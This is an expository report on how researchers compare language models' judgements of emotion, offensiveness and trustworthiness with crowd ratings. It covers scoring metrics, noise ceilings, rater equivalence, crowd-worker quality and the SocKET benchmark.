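# Measuring social awareness in language models: sentiment, offence and trust judgements against crowd baselines

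## Social awareness and the judgements used to test it

Social awareness is the ability to recognise what people feel, expect and would object to in a given social context. To test it in language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, researchers give a model a short account of a social situation, or a message that somebody posted, and ask what a person feels, whether something offends, or whether a person deserves trust. They then compare its answers with those of a crowd, a group of people usually recruited online. This report covers models' judgements about people and leaves out the large, separate literature on how far people trust AI systems.

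*Socially Aware Language Technologies* (Yang, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), an essay in *Computational Linguistics*, defines the term more broadly, as a system's "awareness of social factors, contexts, and dynamics" and of what these imply for the society around it. Social factors include the speaker, the listener, their relationship, the setting, the norms and the purpose of speaking. The essay adds interaction, meaning the exchanges between people and the system, and implication, meaning the system's effects on society, such as the stereotypes it spreads or the jobs it displaces. The definition above is narrower because a test in which a model rates an awkward remark mainly concerns social factors and conversational norms, and does not measure effects on the labour market.

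Theory of mind, the capacity to work out what other people believe, want and feel, is closely related to social awareness. Yang and colleagues distinguish the two because theory of mind concerns only mental states, whereas social awareness also covers what behaviour is appropriate. Someone can know not to shout in a library without inferring anything about a particular reader's mind.

Social awareness matters in practice because systems that lack it can ignore taboos, use language their audience cannot follow, or answer a suicidal user hurtfully, as Yang and colleagues mention. Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on 'The Rise of AI Companions'* (2026) describes a survey in which 27% of American adults who use the internet had significant emotional or social uses for AI. Yam (2026), in *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness*, reports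 that more Americans think chatbots hurt than help people who turn to them for social and mental health support. *Implicit Humanization in Everyday LLM Moral Judgments* (2026) reports that four models asked to judge everyday conflicts complied every time, fully or in part, although three of them more often offered perspectives on the situation than an explicit verdict.

### One remark, three questions

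In this field, a scenario is a short written description of a social situation about which people and models answer the same question. In an invented example, Mara gives her first talk at a new job. Her hands shake and she loses her place twice. In the corridor afterwards, her colleague Tom says in front of two others, "Well, that was brave."

Deciding what Mara feels is a sentiment judgement, which is a judgement about which emotion someone has or how positive or negative an experience or a text is. The answer depends on how Mara thinks the talk went, what she was hoping to hear, and whether she takes "brave" as praise for her nerve or as a polite word for a bad talk.

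An offence judgement is about whether words or behaviour are inappropriate, hurtful or insulting in context. Mara's feelings do not settle whether Tom's remark was offensive, because she might miss a real insult or be hurt by a kind remark. The judgement depends on their relationship, what people in that office normally say after a poor talk, and whether the two onlookers make it worse. Tom's intention matters too, but a remark can hurt without being meant to. Psychologists call an unintended offence a faux pas. Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) point out in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* that to recognise a faux pas, you have to understand both that the speaker does not realise the remark is out of place and that it hurts the hearer.

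Deciding whether to tell Tom a secret requires a trust judgement, which is a judgement of how far one can rely on a person or a statement. The scenario contains almost no evidence for making one. *A Closer Look at How Large Language Models "Trust" Humans* (Lerman and Dover, 2025) uses Mayer and colleagues' definition of trust as a "willingness to be vulnerable to the actions of another party". This willingness leads people to take risks such as sharing confidential information. It depends on the other person's competence, benevolence (whether he means you well) and integrity (whether he keeps to principles you accept). The corridor remark is at best slight evidence of Tom's benevolence and no evidence of whether he keeps secrets, so anyone who judges confidently is relying on a general impression of him.

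Adding a sentence to the story is a way to check that the questions draw on different information. If Mara smiles for the rest of the afternoon, that is a good sign of how she feels, but it isn't evidence of whether Tom is discreet. If everyone present knows that Tom himself froze on stage a month earlier, "brave" starts to sound like sympathy and is harder to call offensive. And if Tom repeated a colleague's account of her divorce around the office last year, Mara should not confide in him, however kindly he meant the remark.

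Clinical psychologists have long asked several questions about one story in this way. Holl-Etten, Schnaderbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Applied Theory of Mind and Large Language Models*, gave two older models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the Faux Pas Test, which psychologists use in research on autism. In one of its stories, Sarah spills coffee on a dress and blurts out that she meant to wear it to Helen's party, which was supposed to be a surprise. The German version has six questions about the people involved: whether anyone said something awkward, who did, why it was awkward, why that person said it, whether Sarah remembered that the party was a surprise, and how Helen felt. Two more questions check that the reader followed the plot. A respondent who misses the awkwardness gets no points for the story, and one who notices it can still lose points on the questions about Sarah's memory or Helen's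 feelings.

Success at one kind of judgement is an unreliable guide to success at another. Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, compared five models with people who had read about a physician who either kept silent about fraudulent billing or reported it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. Most of the models broadly reproduced the human ranking of the physician's moral character across these versions, but they disagreed with people about motive. On a six-point scale, the 125 people in one of the two human samples saw no more desire to help others in a physician who reported than in one who kept quiet (a change of −0.01), and rather more hostility (+0.66). The models' ratings of the desire to help rose by between 0.65 and 3.52 points, while their ratings of hostility barely moved or changed inconsistently.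 Both people and models approved of the whistleblower, but people were suspicious of the physician's motives in a way that the models' ratings largely were not, and the character ratings alone would not have revealed this difference.

### Own rating, average rating, character's view

Researchers can ask for each of these judgements in more than one way, and otherwise similar studies often differ in which way they choose. For offence, a researcher may ask the model for its own rating of Tom's remark from 0 to 9, for a prediction of how offensive the average person would find it, or for a judgement of how offensive Mara, a character in the story, found it.

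Prompts for a model's own view tend to be direct. One in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) instructs the model to argue privately about a moral scenario and then give the score from 1 to 7 that matches its "opinion". The score is usable data whether or not a language model has opinions in any ordinary sense.

A researcher who asks a model for the average person's view has to specify a country and a date, because the "average person" is not well defined without them. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (2025), Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues had models rate how appropriate everyday behaviours are in various settings, such as laughing at a job interview or reading in church. Their prompt described a group of raters from the United States and told the model to "estimate the average rating that these U.S. respondents would give".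 *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) uses nearly the same wording, with a blank for the society. A variant of that prompt places the raters twenty years in the past.

Strimling and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison is awkward, because their models predicted an average while the human participants gave their own ratings. They defend it by arguing that people who rate appropriateness are reporting a shared norm more than a private taste, so each rating is also an estimate of what the group thinks. This seems right for singing on a bus. It is less convincing for trust, because someone who would not confide in Tom is reporting how much risk she herself will take, and people differ in that regardless of what they know about Tom. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*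 (Nguyen, Watts and Whiting, 2025) avoids the problem by asking both its 2,046 participants and its 35 models whether they agreed with each statement and whether they thought most other people would. The models' two answers differed about 10% of the time, mostly over aphorisms. Claude 3 Opus, for instance, disagreed that "eighty percent of success is showing up" but correctly predicted that most people would agree.

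When the topic is loyalty, a model's answers can vary a good deal with the question asked. In *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026), researchers gave six models scenarios in which someone witnesses a crime by a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a relative. They asked whether it is right to report the crime, whether people do report it, and whether the model itself would. In the typical case, every model judged reporting to be right more than 90% of the time. The models predicted that people report much less often, and less still as the relationship grows closer. Their own decisions were nearer to their judgements of what is right. The study compares the three answers with one another and not with a known truth, so it does not show which is accurate. A statement such as "the model would report a friend" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which question the model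 was answering.

Questions about a character differ from the other two because the story sometimes fixes the answer. If somebody moves an object while its owner is out of the room, the owner will look for it in the old place, whatever a crowd may say. Recent models do very well on such questions. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026), GPT-5 correctly answered and justified every question on the Strange Stories, a set of short tales about things like bluffing. A study in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) had models estimate where a character with a false belief would search. GPT-5 gave about 100% to the place that fitted the belief, whereas human adults in an earlier experiment had let their own knowledge of the true location influence their estimates. Scoring a model against the crowd on this task would therefore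 penalise it for being right. The scenario never states Mara's feelings, however, so the crowd's combined answer is the only standard for judging them.

### Scenarios and found messages

Many datasets consist of found messages rather than scenarios. These are tweets, forum comments and other posts that people wrote for their own purposes. Researchers later collected the posts and had annotators label them as angry, sad, offensive and so on. The task looks similar to judging a scenario, but the annotator usually sees the words without the situation and generally doesn't know who wrote them. Zhu, Majumder and colleagues (2025) remark in *Social Intelligence in the Age of LLMs* that who says something often matters as much as what they say.

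In *COBRA Frames*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2023) give the example of "Your English is very good", which is a real compliment from a language teacher to a student but may be an insult from a white man to a non-white colleague. They could find no collection of statements that came with their contexts, so they had GPT-3.5 write plausible situations, speakers and listeners for thousands of statements, and had people check samples. They then trained models to explain what was offensive about a statement, some with the context and some without it. The models without context did worse, with the largest drop in accuracy (29%) where the context reversed the verdict. Emotion labels also depend on context. *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (2026) notes that even where a text names its emotion outright, context still drives how intense or how positive a reader takes it to be.

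Found messages, unlike scenarios, have a real author with real feelings, so it must be clear whose emotion a label describes. *EmoBank*, a collection of sentences that Buechel and Hahn published in 2017, has separate labels for the writer's emotion and the reader's. The two can differ widely. In *Uncovering the Limits of Text-based Emotion Detection* (2021), researchers showed 84 readers posts from a social network whose users tag each post with their own emotion, and asked them to guess the tag. The readers named the exact emotion 11.43% of the time and the broader category 34.26% of the time. Some of the errors come from careless or idiosyncratic tagging, as the researchers acknowledge. Still, when annotators agree that a tweet is angry, they have established only how it reads, and its author may have been joking. With a scenario, everyone at least works from the same facts, though a researcher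 invented them.

### What a language model is, and why its answers vary

A language model is a program that computes the probability of each word or word fragment that could come next in a text. To write an answer, it picks one of these fragments, adds it to the text and computes again. It learns these probabilities from a very large body of writing, and at that stage it only continues whatever text it receives. Developers then apply instruction tuning, further training on requests paired with suitable replies, so that the model answers a question instead of adding to it. In training on human preferences, people (or a model that imitates their choices) compare replies, and developers adjust the model towards the preferred kind. So when a researcher asks for a model's "own" rating of Tom's remark, the model has already had a good deal of training on what people like to read.

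This may affect answers to social questions in particular. Strachan and colleagues told GPT-4 about Lisa, who calls her friend's curtains horrible without knowing that the friend has just bought them. GPT-4 recognised that the friend would be hurt. When asked whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, it tended to reply that the story did not make this clear, which counts as an error on the standard test. When the researchers asked instead whether it was more likely that she knew or that she did not, GPT-4 got every item right. They concluded that it could draw the inference but avoided committing to it, possibly because of developers' measures to keep models from asserting too much. GPT-4 is several generations old, but a low score can still come from the form of the question.

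The same prompt can produce different answers because the model usually picks each fragment of text at random, in proportion to its probability. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks a less likely one. To account for this variation, Strimling and colleagues ran every prompt five times and, in their later comparison of three models, averaged the results. Nguyen and colleagues instead used the probabilities that a model gave to "yes" and "no", and in one analysis treated a 90% probability of "yes" as if 90 out of 100 people had agreed. Small changes to a prompt can also change the answer, even when the idea stays the same. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) attributes this to models being trained on language rather than ideas.

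However, consistent answers are not necessarily good ones. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), two small models each graded 300 machine-written replies three times, and nine people also graded the replies. The models mostly repeated their grades from one round to the next, but their correlation with the human grades was 0.34 for one model and 0.275 for the other, where 1 is perfect agreement.

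## How a model is compared with a crowd

To compare a model with a crowd, researchers collect many ratings of each scenario and combine them into a consensus, either the average rating or the most common answer. They then score both the model and individual people against that consensus in the same way. The people's score is the crowd baseline, and a model's score means little without it, because people disagree with the consensus too. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) point out in *AltRA-Test* that even a human would not get a perfect score, and that how close a human comes depends on the task.

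### The scores

Few participants rate every item. The 555 Americans in the study by Strimling and colleagues each rated 50 of the 555 everyday situations, which gave about 40 ratings per situation. Results can also depend on how the ratings are combined. If five people rate a post 0, 0, 0, 4 and 4, the most common answer is 0, but the average of 1.6 rounds to 2, an answer nobody gave. Alipour, Sen and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs*, computed their results both ways for five collections of offensive posts.

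In the formulas below, xᵢ is the model's answer to item i, cᵢ is the consensus on that item, and m is the number of items. Mean absolute error is the average distance between the two, in points of the rating scale:

MAE = (1/m) × Σ |xᵢ − cᵢ|

Correlation measures whether the model's ratings rise and fall with the consensus. With x̄ and c̄ as the averages over all items, it is

r = Σ (xᵢ − x̄)(cᵢ − c̄) / √[ Σ (xᵢ − x̄)² × Σ (cᵢ − c̄)² ]

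A model can do well on correlation and badly on mean absolute error. If it rates every remark exactly two points more harshly than the crowd does, its correlation is a perfect 1 and its mean absolute error is 2. In a milder case, Strimling and colleagues found that GPT-5 correlated slightly better with the consensus than the older GPT-4.5 did but had a larger error (0.81 points against 0.68).

Where the answers are categories, such as "offensive" and "not offensive", researchers count matches:

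agreement with the majority = (items on which the model gives the crowd's most common answer) / m

They can also rank the model among the participants:

percentage outperformed = 100 × (people with a larger error than the model) / (all people)

To score people fairly, researchers have to remove each person's own rating from the consensus. Suppose four people rate a set of remarks, and any two of them correlate at 0.36. Each person then correlates at 0.72 with the average of all four, but at only 0.48 with the average of the other three. Leave-one-out comparison scores each person against the consensus of the others, so it uses the lower figure. Alipour and colleagues did this with correlations, and Gandhi, Lynch and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like Affective Cognition in Foundation Models*, did it with majority answers to short stories about emotions. In a crowd of 40, including a person's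 own rating in the consensus lowers their measured error by only about 2.5%, so the correction matters mainly for small crowds. In small crowds, it also puts people at a slight disadvantage if the model is scored against the full crowd, because three raters give a noisier consensus than four. Scoring the model against the same reduced consensus removes this disadvantage.

Some participants also happen to get harder situations than others. Strimling and colleagues therefore compared each participant with the models on only the situations that participant had rated, and the results barely changed.

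### Beating people by siding with the majority

Suppose 70% of people say that Tom's remark was offensive and 30% say that it was not. Two people picked at random give the same answer with probability 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. A model that always gives the majority answer agrees with a random person 70% of the time, which is more often than two people agree with each other. It can do this without understanding the situation any better than they do, because it only has to predict which answer is more common. People in the minority may also know which answer is more common and still report what they think.

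The gap looks even bigger if the researcher switches standards partway through. Against the majority answer, the same model scores 100% and a random person 70%. Comparing the model's 100% with the 58% of the time that two people agree with each other would be a plain error, since the first figure measures agreement with the crowd and the second measures agreement with an individual. Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021) warn against mixing the two in *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* and insist on using the same raters as the standard for both the model and the person.

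They also object to majority scoring where no objective truth exists. It penalises a model as much for missing a verdict that 51% of people share as for missing one that 95% share. Resnick and colleagues prove that the average of a model's scores against individual raters is an unbiased estimate of how well it serves the population, and that a score against the majority can be badly off. If 60% of people would call every post in a set offensive, a model that always answers "offensive" satisfies 60% of people, but its score against the majority of a large panel approaches 100%. The argument applies well to hurtful remarks but is weaker for questions that a scenario settles, such as whether Sarah remembered that the party was a surprise, because a dissenting rater may have misread the scenario.

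### How many people a model is worth

An error of 0.8 points is hard to interpret by itself, but it converts into a number of people. Take an item whose ratings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2. (The figures of Strimling and colleagues imply a spread of about that size on their scale from 0 to 9.) One person's rating is on average 2 × √(2/π), or about 1.6 points, from the true average, meaning the one that an unlimited number of raters would give. Individual errors partly cancel in an average, so the average of n people has an expected error of about 1.6/√n. A model with error E is therefore worth

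n = (1.6 / E)²

people. With an error of 0.8, it is worth four.

This model is only as accurate as the average of four people's ratings, yet it would outperform almost every individual. If all participants are equally noisy and each rates 50 items, nearly all of them will have a mean absolute error between 1.2 and 2.0, compared with the model's 0.8. The same model can therefore be described as "more accurate than 99% of people" or "worth four people", though the first sounds more impressive in a headline.

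The calculation treats the consensus as exact. With only ten raters per item, the consensus is off by about half a point, so some of the model's apparent error is the crowd's. Allowing for this, a model with a measured error of 0.8 would be as accurate as the average of nearly seven people rather than four. The number of people also doesn't show what kind of error the model makes. People's errors are largely random, so averaging more people reduces them, but a model that misreads a certain kind of remark will misread it again however often it is asked.

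Resnick and colleagues estimate how many people a model is equivalent to from the data, without assuming a bell curve. They draw panels of one or more people from the ratings, combine each panel's answers, and score the result against a person outside the panel. The model's "rater equivalence" is the size of the smallest panel that does as well as the model. A 2017 program for spotting personal attacks in Wikipedia comments had a rater equivalence of 4.2, which rose to 7.6 after they adjusted its probabilities to match observed frequencies. A program that judged the credibility of news events from the wording of tweets had a rater equivalence of 0.48. It was as informative as asking one person about 48% of the events and using the base rate for the rest.

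In *Large Language Models and the Wisdom of Small Crowds*, Trott (2024) calculated a similar "number needed to beat" for GPT-4. This is the number of new participants needed for their average to correlate better with previously published ratings than GPT-4's answers do. The number was two for how related two uses of a word are, three for how concrete a word is, and eleven for how positive or negative a word is, the task closest to a sentiment judgement. These results used a rank-based correlation, and the choice of formula mattered. With the ordinary correlation given above, no sample Trott could draw beat GPT-4 on the positive–negative ratings, and a single person did about as well as the model on relatedness.

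### The noise ceiling

The average of a few people is a noisy standard, and even a perfect predictor will not match it completely. The noise ceiling is the highest score that such a predictor could reach. To calculate it, researchers first need the reliability of the ratings, which is the share of their variation that comes from real differences between items and not from the quirks of whoever rated them. For a single rater, reliability equals the correlation to expect between two people who rate the same items, as *SCRIBE* (2026), a study of word meaning, explains. The Spearman–Brown formula converts this single-rater reliability, ρ₁, into the reliability of the average of k people:

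ρₖ = kρ₁ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ₁)

If ρ₁ is 0.36 and the consensus averages four people, ρ₄ is 1.44/2.08, or about 0.69.

Uto (2026), in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, derives the ceiling for correlation from a simple model of the data, in which the consensus on an item is its true average plus random error. Because the error is unrelated to the true average, the correlation between the two works out as the standard deviation of the true averages divided by that of the consensus. The square of this ratio is the reliability, so

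ceiling = √ρₖ = √0.69 ≈ 0.83

A single person brings noise of her own, and her expected correlation with the consensus of four others is

typical person = √(ρ₁ × ρₖ) = √(0.36 × 0.69) ≈ 0.50

The judgements of two individual people correlate at only 0.36. Essay-scoring researchers have often treated the agreement between two human graders as the upper limit on a machine's performance, but Uto shows that the true limit is higher, because both graders are noisy and a machine's predictions need not be.

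The gap between the ceiling and the typical person can be very wide. In *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026), 80 trained raters scored the fluency of people speaking a second language. The average of so many raters has almost no noise, which puts the ceiling at 0.99. The formula predicts 0.60 for a single rater, and the measured figure was 0.62. A program could therefore score slightly higher than the typical trained rater and still be more than a third of a point below the ceiling.

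With too few raters, the ceiling is so low that a good model looks mediocre. *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) asked people how safe streets looked in photographs, and two people who saw the same photograph differed by 1.17 points on average. For that study, the ceiling would be 0.37 with one rating per photograph, 0.78 with ten and 0.87 with twenty. The number of raters needed also depends on the material. To reach a reliability of 0.90, *SCRIBE* needed about 14 raters per item when words appeared out of context and 25 to 29 when they appeared in context. Research on social scenarios may therefore need more raters, because the scenarios consist of context.

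When researchers have no direct estimate of reliability, they can split the raters into two random halves, correlate the halves' averages, and use the Spearman–Brown formula to scale the result to the whole crowd. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) does this, then lowers the ceiling further to account for the model's own inconsistency, setting it at the square root of the product of human and model reliability. *Rho-Perfect* (Cumlin, 2026) estimates the ceiling for data in which people disagree more about some items than others, as they normally do with remarks like Tom's.

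*How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) calculates both the leave-one-out score of a typical person and the limit for a noiseless model, and uses the word "ceiling" for each. A report that a model has "exceeded the human ceiling" usually means only that it beat the typical person's score, which a model can do quite easily.

### Better than a person, as good as the crowd

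A model can be better than the average person without being as good as the crowd. With the numbers above (a single-rater reliability of 0.36 and a consensus of four raters), a model that correlates at 0.60 with the consensus beats the typical person, who reaches 0.50, and does about as well as the average of two people. To be as good as the crowd, it would have to match a fresh group of four, whose average would correlate with the first group's at 0.69. A perfect predictor would reach 0.83. Any average of independent ratings tends to beat most of the people in it, so a model that has absorbed the general drift of opinion can easily beat the average person and still fall short of the crowd.

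The claim that matters depends on how the model will be used. A researcher who wants to replace one paid annotator needs only the weaker claim, that the model does about as well as an individual annotator. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) provides a statistical test of this claim. The test leaves out each annotator in turn and checks whether the model agrees with the remaining annotators about as well as the absent one does. The model passes if it wins against at least half of the annotators. Because the test makes an allowance for the model's lower cost, the model can win against an annotator while being slightly worse.

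Omar and colleagues designed a test for crowds in which different people label different items. They repeatedly draw three human answers per item, replace one with the model's, and check that disagreement among the three does not rise by more than 10%. Across 18 models and 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video, 35% of model-dataset pairs passed with a standard prompt and 47% with the best prompt for each. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of the 20 datasets. No model passed on the datasets about loneliness, persuasion or hate speech. On loneliness, agreement among people was 0.90, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and adding any of the models lowered it to 0.61 or less.

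Whether a model passes depends on the crowd it is compared with. In simulations by Omar and colleagues, a model that answered at random started to pass once human agreement fell below 0.1, because people agreed so little that random answers could hardly lower the agreement further. They advise against running the test when human agreement is below 0.2.

### Careless and AI-assisted crowd workers

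Crowd workers who click at random add noise to the consensus, which lowers the model's score, but they also lower the crowd baseline and give the model more people to outperform. Trott screened participants so that bad human data would not give GPT-4 an unfair advantage. He excluded those who failed a check question (such as an instruction to answer "1") or whose ratings correlated below 0.1 with the published ones. In the positive–negative task, 142 of 200 people remained. Screening by agreement can also remove honest people with unusual views, making the crowd look more united than it is.

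Some careless respondents say yes whatever the question is, which pushes the consensus on a question such as "Is this offensive?" towards yes. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, tested trap questions, a commercial screening system, and matching names to a voter register as ways of catching bad respondents among 11,114 American adults. Removing such respondents generally improved the data, but no method solved the problem reliably, and matching against the register increased error by throwing out valid respondents.

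A newer worry is that crowd workers may get their answers from a chatbot, so that measured agreement between models and people would partly be agreement among models. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* by Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), 44 of 100 researchers who had collected free-text answers from crowds reported seeing machine-written ones, judging mostly by the style or by how suspiciously fast the worker had finished. Nine of the survey's 155 respondents admitted using AI to answer parts of it.

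The share of researchers who have ever encountered AI-assisted submissions is a poor guide to how much data they affect. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence. It links the ChatGPT histories of 408 workers on the recruitment platform Prolific to 712,930 submissions. All the workers used ChatGPT weekly and had donated their data. Although 68% had used ChatGPT on a study at least once, it contributed to only 1% of submissions, with no detectable rise over more than three years. 5% of the workers accounted for 64% of the AI-assisted submissions. The 1% figure excludes other chatbots, which most of these workers also used, and Prolific is one of the better platforms.

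The findings are less reassuring for social judgements, because more than half of the assisted submissions included AI content for a subjective question, such as an attitude or an evaluation. About half involved ratings or multiple choice, which Prolific's detector for AI-written text does not cover.

If a share p of the crowd copies the model's rating, the consensus moves towards that rating and the model's measured error shrinks by the same share. At 1%, an error of 0.80 becomes 0.79, a negligible change. At 30%, a rate that some earlier studies of writing tasks reported, it becomes 0.56. By the formula above, a model worth four people would then appear to be worth eight.

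Researchers sometimes cause the same distortion by showing annotators a model's suggestions to save time. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), an experiment with 410 annotators on subjective tasks, the suggestions did not make people faster, but people readily adopted them. Grading the model against the resulting annotations raised its score on some labels by as much as 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1. Experts were also influenced in *The LLM Effect* (2024), agreeing with a model 43.9% of the time when they worked alone and 71.5% of the time when they saw its answers.

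### Different instructions, and items the model has seen before

A comparison is cleanest when people and models answer the same question in the same form, but often they don't. If the model predicts the crowd's answer while people give their own views, the 30% in the 70–30 example lose points for answering honestly.

The answer format also affects the comparison. In Strimling and colleagues' study, the models could use two decimals, while the participants had to choose whole numbers. This favoured the models, because an average is rarely a whole number. Rounding GPT-4.5's estimates raised its error from 0.68 to 0.75, but it still did better than nearly all participants. Trott gave GPT-4 instructions as close as possible to those given to people.

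Data contamination, the presence of test items in a model's training data, is harder to rule out. The harm may be small if the training data included only the scenarios, but if it also included the crowd's ratings, the model may be recalling the answers. One precaution is to use ratings published after the model's training data ends. For example, one of Trott's four datasets, on how much words sound like what they mean, appeared in 2023, and GPT-4's training data ended in September 2021. Another precaution is to write new items, though this works only for models trained before the items are published. Gandhi and colleagues had a language model fill in a template to produce 1,280 new questions, then collected answers from 567 people.

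The noise ceiling can help detect whether a model has memorised the published averages. Even a model that estimates the true average for each item perfectly cannot predict the chance errors of the particular people who rated it, but a model that has memorised the published averages reproduces those errors. If the ceiling is 0.83, a correlation of 0.95 is therefore a reason to suspect memorisation. A score below the ceiling does not rule out memorisation, since the model may have memorised only some of the items.

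## Benchmarks that test sentiment, offence and trust together

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a fixed way of scoring the answers, so researchers can use it to compare models. Most benchmarks of social judgement test only one kind of judgement. Choi, Pei and colleagues (2023), in *Do LLMs Understand Social Knowledge?*, combined 58 tasks from 35 existing datasets into a benchmark called SocKET, with separate categories for sentiment, offensiveness and trustworthiness. The models they tested are now several generations old. They concluded that trust is the hardest category, but this depends heavily on which tasks they counted as trust and how they averaged the scores.

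### The tasks in SocKET

Choi and colleagues drew on research in linguistics, communication and psychology to choose five categories: offensiveness (24 tasks), sentiment and emotion (13), trustworthiness (10), "social factors" such as politeness and empathy (6), and humour and sarcasm (5). They then searched the datasets published at the main language-technology conferences since 2015 and found more than 100 candidates. They dropped tasks on which BERT, a small early language model, could score above 0.95 after training, because these were too easy to show progress. The benchmark has 2.6 million items, all in English. Most are existing texts, such as messages, rather than scenarios.

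In the sentiment tasks, a model labels the emotion in a tweet or a line of everyday dialogue, predicts which of 20 emojis went with a tweet, or rates how positive, excited and in control a sentence from EmoBank sounds. In the offensiveness tasks, it determines whether a comment is toxic, threatening or condescending, whether it implies a stereotype, or which of its words cause the offence. Two datasets supply 13 of these 24 tasks, because each has several labels per comment and every label counts as a task.

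Four of the trustworthiness tasks are about bragging about achievements, actions, possessions or personal traits. In others, a model has to recognise exaggeration, pick the biased one of two versions of a sentence, find the propaganda in a news article, or spot a rumour. In the last two, the model reads messages between players of the strategy game Diplomacy and judges whether the sender was lying and whether the recipient believed the message.

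### F1 and the scores

Most of the scores are F1 scores, which are stricter than the plain percentage of correct answers. Suppose that 90 of 100 messages are honest and 10 are lies. A program that always answers "honest" is right 90% of the time and has never caught a liar. F1 exposes this by combining two quantities for each label. Precision is the share of items given the label that deserve it, and recall is the share of items deserving the label that receive it:

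F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If 90% of statements are honest, a model that always answers "honest" has a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 1 for that label, so its F1 is about 0.95. Its F1 for "lie" is 0. SocKET uses macro F1, the average over the labels, which is 0.47 here. Always guessing one label scores far lower when there are many labels. With 20 equally common emojis, it gives a macro F1 of about 0.005.

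For tasks with numerical ratings, Choi and colleagues scored each model by the correlation between its ratings and the human ratings, rescaled so that a perfect correlation scores 1 and no correlation scores 0.5. They then averaged the task scores within each category.

| | Sentiment and emotion | Offensiveness | Trustworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always guessing the commonest label | 0.12 | 0.42 | 0.41 |
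| GPT-3.5, with a prompt only | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| DeBERTa-V3, trained on each task | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.66 |

DeBERTa-V3 is tiny by current standards, with under 100 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). But it was trained on thousands of labelled examples for most tasks, while GPT-3.5 was given only an instruction. Most of the other models given only a prompt did little better than guessing. The chat version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters scored 0.24 on trustworthiness, well below the guessing baseline. Larger models did not reliably do better, though apart from GPT-3.5 the largest had only 13 billion parameters.

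### Is trust the hardest?

Choi and colleagues concluded that trustworthiness is the hardest category. They suggested that a model can often detect humour from cues such as sentiment, but judging trust takes more understanding of context. The table gives their conclusion some support, since GPT-3.5 beat guessing by only 0.04 on trustworthiness, against 0.13 on offensiveness and 0.45 on sentiment.

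However, GPT-3.5's lead over the guessing baseline on sentiment is inflated. The published averages match the task scores only if guessing scores zero on the rating tasks, but elsewhere in the same results it scores 0.50 on them. Using 0.50 for the four of 13 sentiment tasks that use ratings raises the sentiment baseline from 0.12 to about 0.27 and cuts GPT-3.5's lead to 0.30. Trustworthiness has no rating tasks, so its baseline doesn't change, and its lead is still the smallest of any category.

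GPT-3.5's trust score is low partly because unusable answers counted as wrong. The model gave a usable answer to only 92% of the trustworthiness items, compared with 99% or more in the other categories. The breakdown by format suggests that almost all the unusable answers came from one task, choosing the biased version of a sentence. This task is easy for a trained model (DeBERTa-V3 scored 0.98). If GPT-3.5 had answered those items correctly, its trust average would have been roughly 0.53, almost level with its offensiveness average.

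The averages also hide large differences within each category. DeBERTa-V3 scored 0.58 on judging whether the Diplomacy player was lying and 0.59 on whether the recipient believed it. But among the 32 tasks with more than 1,000 test items, its three lowest scores were on sentiment tasks: 0.24 for sorting texts into 13 emotions, 0.34 for emojis and 0.38 for emotions in dialogue. Low scores are expected on these tasks because they have many labels, so an average over tasks with two labels and tasks with twenty is a poor measure of which social judgement is harder.

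SocKET has no crowd baseline either, so a score of 0.58 on detecting lies could be a failure or close to the best anyone could do. A competent liar tries to avoid wording that would reveal the lie, and the model does not see the rest of the game. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks do not specify the social context.

The most serious problem is that none of the category's ten tasks resembles deciding whether to tell Tom a secret. Someone who brags about a new car may keep secrets well, and someone who passes on a rumour may believe it. The closest task is judging whether a Diplomacy player believed a message, because its labels record whether a real person trusted another. But that judgement is about a single message, and judging the person needs separate tests. The low scores therefore show that models of 2023 were bad at detecting several kinds of unreliable text, but give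 very little evidence of how they judged people.

### Training on one trust task barely helps with another

Choi and colleagues tested whether learning one task helps a model with others by training it on one task, using it to make predictions on another, and correlating those predictions with the correct labels. They did this for every pair among 55 tasks, leaving out the three in which a model marks words in a text. Correlations were strong within offensiveness, sentiment and social factors but scarce within trustworthiness, which suggests that trustworthiness is not a single skill.

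The strong result for offensiveness is partly due to overlap between its tasks, since a comment labelled "toxic" is often also labelled "insult" in the same dataset. But some transfer also occurred between datasets. Models trained on one collection of toxic comments predicted personal abuse in a second collection better than a model trained on the second collection did. Training on politeness tasks also improved results on offensiveness tasks, and vice versa.

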